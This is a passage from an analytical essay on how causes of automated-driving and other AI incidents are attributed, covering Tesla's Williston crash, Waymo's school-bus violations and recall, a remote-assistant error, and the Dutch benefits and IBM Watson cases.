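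The truck driver failed to yield, and Brown neither braked nor steered, although the NTSB found that both could see well enough to act in time. Brown used the automation for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected his hands on the steering wheel for only 25 seconds of that, but the NTSB considers steering-wheel contact a poor indicator of attention. It concluded that Brown relied too much on the automation, but it could not determine why he was inattentive. Raji and Dobbe describe him as "bewildered and terrified" in the face of the danger, but investigators found no sign that he knew a crash was coming.

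Tesla instructed owners in its manual to use Autopilot only on limited-access roads, but Brown was able to switch it on along a highway with crossing traffic. Autopilot used GPS and road data to identify the type of road, so Tesla could have blocked its use on that highway. Autopilot also ran for almost six minutes without detecting his hands on the wheel. The NTSB named this permissive design as a contributing factor. After the crash, Tesla shortened the time before an alert and made it depend partly on the type of road, but drivers could still use Autopilot wherever the lane markings were adequate.

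The Williston crash therefore had all three kinds of cause, though the organizational evidence is thinner than in Tempe. None of the NTSB's 13 findings concerns how Tesla managed safety or why it left Autopilot available on unsuitable roads. Board member Christopher Hart came closest to addressing these questions in a separate statement, which Sumwalt joined. He called the crash an example of what can happen when automation is introduced "because we can", without enough thought for the people using it.

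Tesla may have managed safety better than ATG did, but the NTSB also organized the two investigations differently. In Williston, it set up groups for human performance, data recorders, injuries, the highway, the vehicles and the trucking company's operations. In Tempe, an operations group documented ATG's policies and staffing, and the NTSB could use those facts to support its findings on safety culture. This difference was partly justified, because Uber employed Vasquez and had a duty to supervise her, while Brown was a customer driving his own car.

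### Two agencies, one crash

NHTSA's defects office also examined the Williston crash. According to Popular Science's *Tesla’s fatal crash can’t be blamed on software errors*, the office looked for a unique failure, such as a production error or a faulty part, and found none. It noted that the car's emergency braking was meant to prevent rear-end collisions and was not designed to work reliably when another vehicle crossed the car's path.

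The NTSB agreed with NHTSA about the braking. NHTSA wanted to know whether something had failed, and it found no failure because the system had worked within its known limits. The NTSB wanted to prevent future crashes, so it also asked why Brown could use the system where those limits were dangerous. Someone relying only on NHTSA's result would probably classify Williston as human error, while someone using the NTSB's report would classify it as a mixture.

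Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel argued in 2009 that investigators generally find the kinds of cause that their method leads them to look for. Other accounts of the Williston crash fit this pattern. In its first statement, as Dobbe quotes it, Tesla mentioned a white trailer against a bright sky and stressed the driver's duty to stay engaged with his hands on the wheel. Raji and Dobbe, who emphasize missing safeguards, write that journalists concentrated on the engineering failure.

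The NTSB's report on the Williston crash also reflects the agency's own interests. It has a section on radio links that let vehicles tell each other their position and speed, and it repeats two recommendations about them from 2013. Such a link might have helped at Williston, but its absence is a cause only in a weak sense, because almost any crash would have gone differently with some safeguard that nobody had installed yet.

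### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to stay stopped. Starting in September 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses in Austin. Waymo reported no resulting collisions.

The company explained the fault in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In simplified form, it worked like this:

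1. The software had features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses.

2. A release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do.

3. With the new predictions, the software could conclude that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way.

4. The car then drove on to clear the way, although the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

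The features in step 1 had existed earlier and caused this behavior only when combined with the new predictions. Similarly, ATG's rule on tracking history did harm because the classification kept changing. An engineer who tested either part alone could have missed the problem. Dobbe draws a similar lesson from Leveson, who argues that reliable components are neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe system.

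The chronology in Waymo's filing begins on September 22, when the company's monitoring detected the first known event. In October, its engineers found the cause while investigating an increase in such events. An internal safety committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule on October 30, 38 days after the first event. All 3,067 affected cars had the fix by November 17, 56 days after the first event. The cars continued to encounter school buses during this time, and Waymo linked 12 citations between September 25 and November 14 to the fault.

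The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while students were traveling to and from school. Its letter listed 19 incidents, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email in which an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had complied or planned to. Waymo apparently did not comply, because the district repeated the request in January, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). By then the district had counted 23 incidents.

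Waymo defended itself by comparing its cars with human drivers. Before deciding on a recall, its safety board reviewed how often people illegally pass school buses. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed that Waymo had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). If this is right, it is a good argument for keeping the service in general. But the district was asking only about a few particular hours, and the comparison is a weaker argument for driving with a known fault during those hours.

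Waymo responded better than ATG in one respect, because its monitoring found the fault and a committee acted on it. Yet both companies kept driving on public roads despite knowing of a weakness. ATG had a safety driver who was supposed to compensate for it, whereas Waymo had no one in the car.

### The remote assistant

On January 12, 2026, two months after the fix, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin. This time, a person in a remote location contributed to the error. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the incident.

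The bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The Waymo car, coming from the opposite direction with nobody inside, was the first vehicle to stop. Three human-driven cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent the company's remote assistance service the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth human-driven car passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No," and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. A fifth human-driven car, which had been behind the Waymo car, followed it.

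The agent's wrong answer was a human cause in the strict sense, because the car had stopped correctly and moved off after receiving it. There are also plausible technical and organizational causes. The software could not determine on its own whether the bus's signals were active, and Waymo had designed the system so that one mistaken answer could send the car past the bus. Waymo could have required a second check or kept the car stationary until the stop arms retracted.

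It is too early to say how much blame the agent deserves, because the NTSB's account does not cover what the agent could see, how long they had to answer or how many cars they were assisting. A blurred image or a rushed shift would make the company more responsible. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has also raised concerns about how companies use remote assistance operators.

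This episode may help explain why the violations continued. Waymo's fix stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the way over waiting for a school bus, but it could not prevent a violation if the car moved because of a remote agent's answer. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA later opened a review of the recall because most of the incidents had occurred after the company said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. The number of later incidents that involved remote staff is not public.

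### Where the human part goes when nobody is driving

Vasquez's job was to watch continuously and step in without being asked, whereas a remote assistant advises the car only when it sends a question. Research on complacency concerns people who monitor a system for long periods, so it applies poorly to remote assistants. A remote assistant can be fully alert and still give a wrong answer because the view is poor or the question is unclear. A related danger may be that an assistant who gives the same answer to hundreds of routine questions begins to give it out of habit, but nothing published so far suggests that this happened in Austin.

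Waymo's explanation of the autumn 2025 violations includes no front-line human. The people whose actions mattered were the engineers who changed the prediction software and the committee members who decided when to release a fix. Those actions are organizational causes under the definitions used here.

This affects the question of whether AI incidents move through ages of safety. When a company removes the driver, it also removes the person whose mistakes investigators would have listed as human causes. The remaining human decisions happen inside the company, often weeks before an incident. A count of causes over time could then show human causes declining and organizational causes rising, even if people made just as many mistakes as before. This apparent new age of safety would mostly reflect a change in where people work.

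### A collision that resists the pattern

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, as she ran across the street to her elementary school from behind a double-parked SUV. Her injuries were minor. In a statement that Blad quotes, Waymo said that its system detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her.

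If the company's account is accurate, the software did not misread the child or hesitate to brake, and no employee failed to intervene, so this incident lacks two of the three causes. According to the NTSB, a remote agent called 911 after the collision and later directed the car to the curb. The people whose conduct clearly contributed were the child and whoever had double-parked, neither of whom was operating the system.

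Waymo added that, in its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. This supports the claim that the car reacted well, but it doesn't show whether the car should have been going 17 mph there. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and a careful person might already have slowed down.

If the car had approached about 1 mph slower, it would have avoided hitting the child, assuming she stepped out the same distance ahead and the car braked equally hard over the same distance. At a given rate of braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its initial and final speeds. From 17 to 6 mph, that difference is 17² − 6² = 253, so the same braking would bring a car to a complete stop from √253, or about 15.9 mph.

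That makes the speed a cause under the but-for test, but not necessarily a fault. A car can always go slower, and at some point the extra caution is no longer worthwhile. NHTSA was right to ask whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school during drop-off. If the agency decides that it did not, the main cause will probably be organizational if Waymo chose that behavior, or technical if the software departed from what the company intended. If the agency decides that the car was cautious enough, the Santa Monica incident will be a fairly clear counterexample to the idea that AI incidents always combine all three kinds of cause.

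### Two cases away from the road

Car crashes are a narrow basis for a claim about AI, partly because many other AI failures, unlike crashes, do not happen at a definite time and place.

Dobbe discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. They had used a risk classification system whose algorithms, Dobbe writes, discriminated by ethnicity and income. Many families fell into debt, and some had to give up their homes. He attributes the harm to a system that acted on illegitimate inputs, had no information about how its decisions affected people and lacked safeguards, all within a policy that dehumanized the families.

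This account emphasizes both technical and organizational causes. Individual officials must have opened the files and sent the demands, but Dobbe does not examine what any of them did. He looks for missing controls, so his analysis focuses on the institution. A study that followed a single case from the risk score to the demand for payment might find many front-line human causes. It might also find that officials followed their instructions correctly, in which case the scandal's causes would be only technical and organizational.

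The second case is a medical system that caused no reported accident. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on an IBM Watson tool for advising on cancer treatment. According to Raji and Dobbe, privacy law prevented its developers from using patient records, so they relied on treatment guidelines and journal articles. The tool's advice was often too general to help, and the tool adapted poorly to new findings. The program ended without any physician trusting the tool enough to use it on actual patients.

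In this case, the technology had serious limits and the organization had invested heavily in it, but the doctors, unlike Brown and Vasquez, noticed that the system was unreliable and acted accordingly. The case would therefore not appear on a list of AI accidents.

### The incidents side by side

| Incident | Technical | Front-line human | Organizational | Who investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
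| Williston, 2016 | Not designed to detect crossing traffic | Inattentive driver; truck driver failed to yield | Autopilot available on unsuitable roads | NTSB, in depth but late; NHTSA, for defects |
| Waymo and school buses, autumn 2025 | New predictions triggered an existing feature | None reported | Kept driving during school hours before the fix | Waymo itself; NHTSA |
| Waymo and school bus, January 2026 | Software could not settle whether signals were active | Remote agent answered wrongly | One answer could send the car on | NTSB, not finished |
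| Santa Monica, 2026 | None known | None known | Possibly the speed near a school | NHTSA and NTSB, not finished |
| Dutch benefits scandal | Discriminatory risk classification | Not examined | No safeguards for families | Dobbe's account draws on the Dutch data protection authority |

In this small sample, technical and organizational causes often occur together, while front-line human causes are less common. Williston is the closest match to Tempe, as expected, since both cars depended on a person to watch the road. The January school bus incident may turn out to be another match. The autumn violations have no reported front-line human cause, and Santa Monica may have had only one cause inside the company, or none.

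Some of the empty cells may well be gaps in the evidence. But the same could be said of any counterexample to the claim that Tempe is typical, so it isn't a reason to assume that the missing causes exist.

### What investigators could see

Of the finished investigations in the table, only Williston's is comparable in depth to Tempe's, and even there investigators had trouble getting access to evidence. The NTSB learned of the crash when NHTSA opened its own inquiry in late June, and it sent a team on July 13, 67 days after the crash. Only Tesla could retrieve the data from the car, and the NTSB concluded that nobody can analyze or verify such data without the manufacturer's help. The truck driver refused an interview, according to Good Morning America, so investigators did not know whether he had seen the car.

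The school bus violations are better documented in one way. The buses carried cameras that record passing vehicles, so the district could prove a violation without Waymo's help. If the software had made a similar mistake where nobody else was filming, Waymo might have been the only one to know. Waymo's explanation of the fault still depends on its own engineers.

The recall filing also shows how a form can influence which causes are reported. The form has fields for the component, part number, supplier and remedy, but none for remote staff or management. Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank and explained the software problem elsewhere in the form. Outsiders can discuss the organizational side only because Waymo volunteered the dates of its committee decisions in the chronology.

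NHTSA can ask companies for more information. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened its inquiry in October 2025 after media reports. In December it sent Waymo a formal request, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). But a written request depends on the agency knowing what to ask and the company answering fully. After a Cruise robotaxi with no driver aboard crashed in San Francisco in October 2023, a dispute arose over what Cruise had disclosed.

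The NTSB's investigation of the school bus incidents should go further, and both the school district and Waymo are parties to it. The agency has since added an incident from March 25, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects a final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began, or between January 2027 and January 2028. Waymo's software will have changed many times by then.

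### How selection can inflate or hide the mixture

An in-depth investigation can make the causes of an accident look more mixed than they were if it starts from a list of categories. An agency that examines equipment, operators and management will usually find something to criticize in each, and a fatal crash gives it a reason to include what it finds. The but-for test, which asks whether the crash would have happened without a given fault, partly corrects for this. The drug-testing lapses at ATG, for example, were real faults, but the test would exclude them as causes.

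Safeguards also make mixed causes more common in accident records, because the records leave out the mistakes that safeguards caught. In a hypothetical case, a company's software misjudges 1,000 pedestrians, and its safety drivers catch 990 of the mistakes. The other ten lead to crashes. Every crash has both a technical and a human cause, so human failure appears in 100 percent of the recorded crashes, although the drivers missed only 1 percent of the software's mistakes. This mixture results from how the company arranged its safeguards and is not evidence that software and drivers tend to fail together.

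The Watson case matters for the same reason. Incidents in which a person catches the mistake are seldom recorded, so nearly all the human causes on record are failures. When a car has no driver, no one inside can catch the mistake, and a technical failure alone may cause a crash.

Shallow investigations hide the mixture of technical, human and organizational causes. Most AI incidents will never be investigated as thoroughly as the Tempe crash, and the only record may be a news story, a company's statement or a defect filing. Each tends to emphasize one kind of cause. If the NTSB had not investigated the January school bus incident, the public might never have learned of the remote agent's answer, and the case would have looked like another software error.

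These effects work against each other, and a few chosen cases can't reliably show which is larger. Raji and Dobbe conclude that the reported causes of many AI failures are "hardly ever" a technological malfunction. This fits Tempe and Williston, but those crashes are among the handful of real cases they chose to illustrate three problems in AI safety, so their sample can't be used to estimate how common such causes are. They were also looking for failures that a purely technical view would miss.

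Counting causes in a large incident database would address the small number of cases, but not the unevenness of the investigations. If a database entry rests on one news story about a software error, a coder can record only the software error. When an entry listed no organizational cause, it would usually be because nobody had looked for one. A fair count would have to record how thoroughly each incident was investigated and compare it only with incidents that had received similar scrutiny. It would also need to separate systems with a human supervisor from those without one, because the supervisor's presence largely determines whether a human cause can appear.
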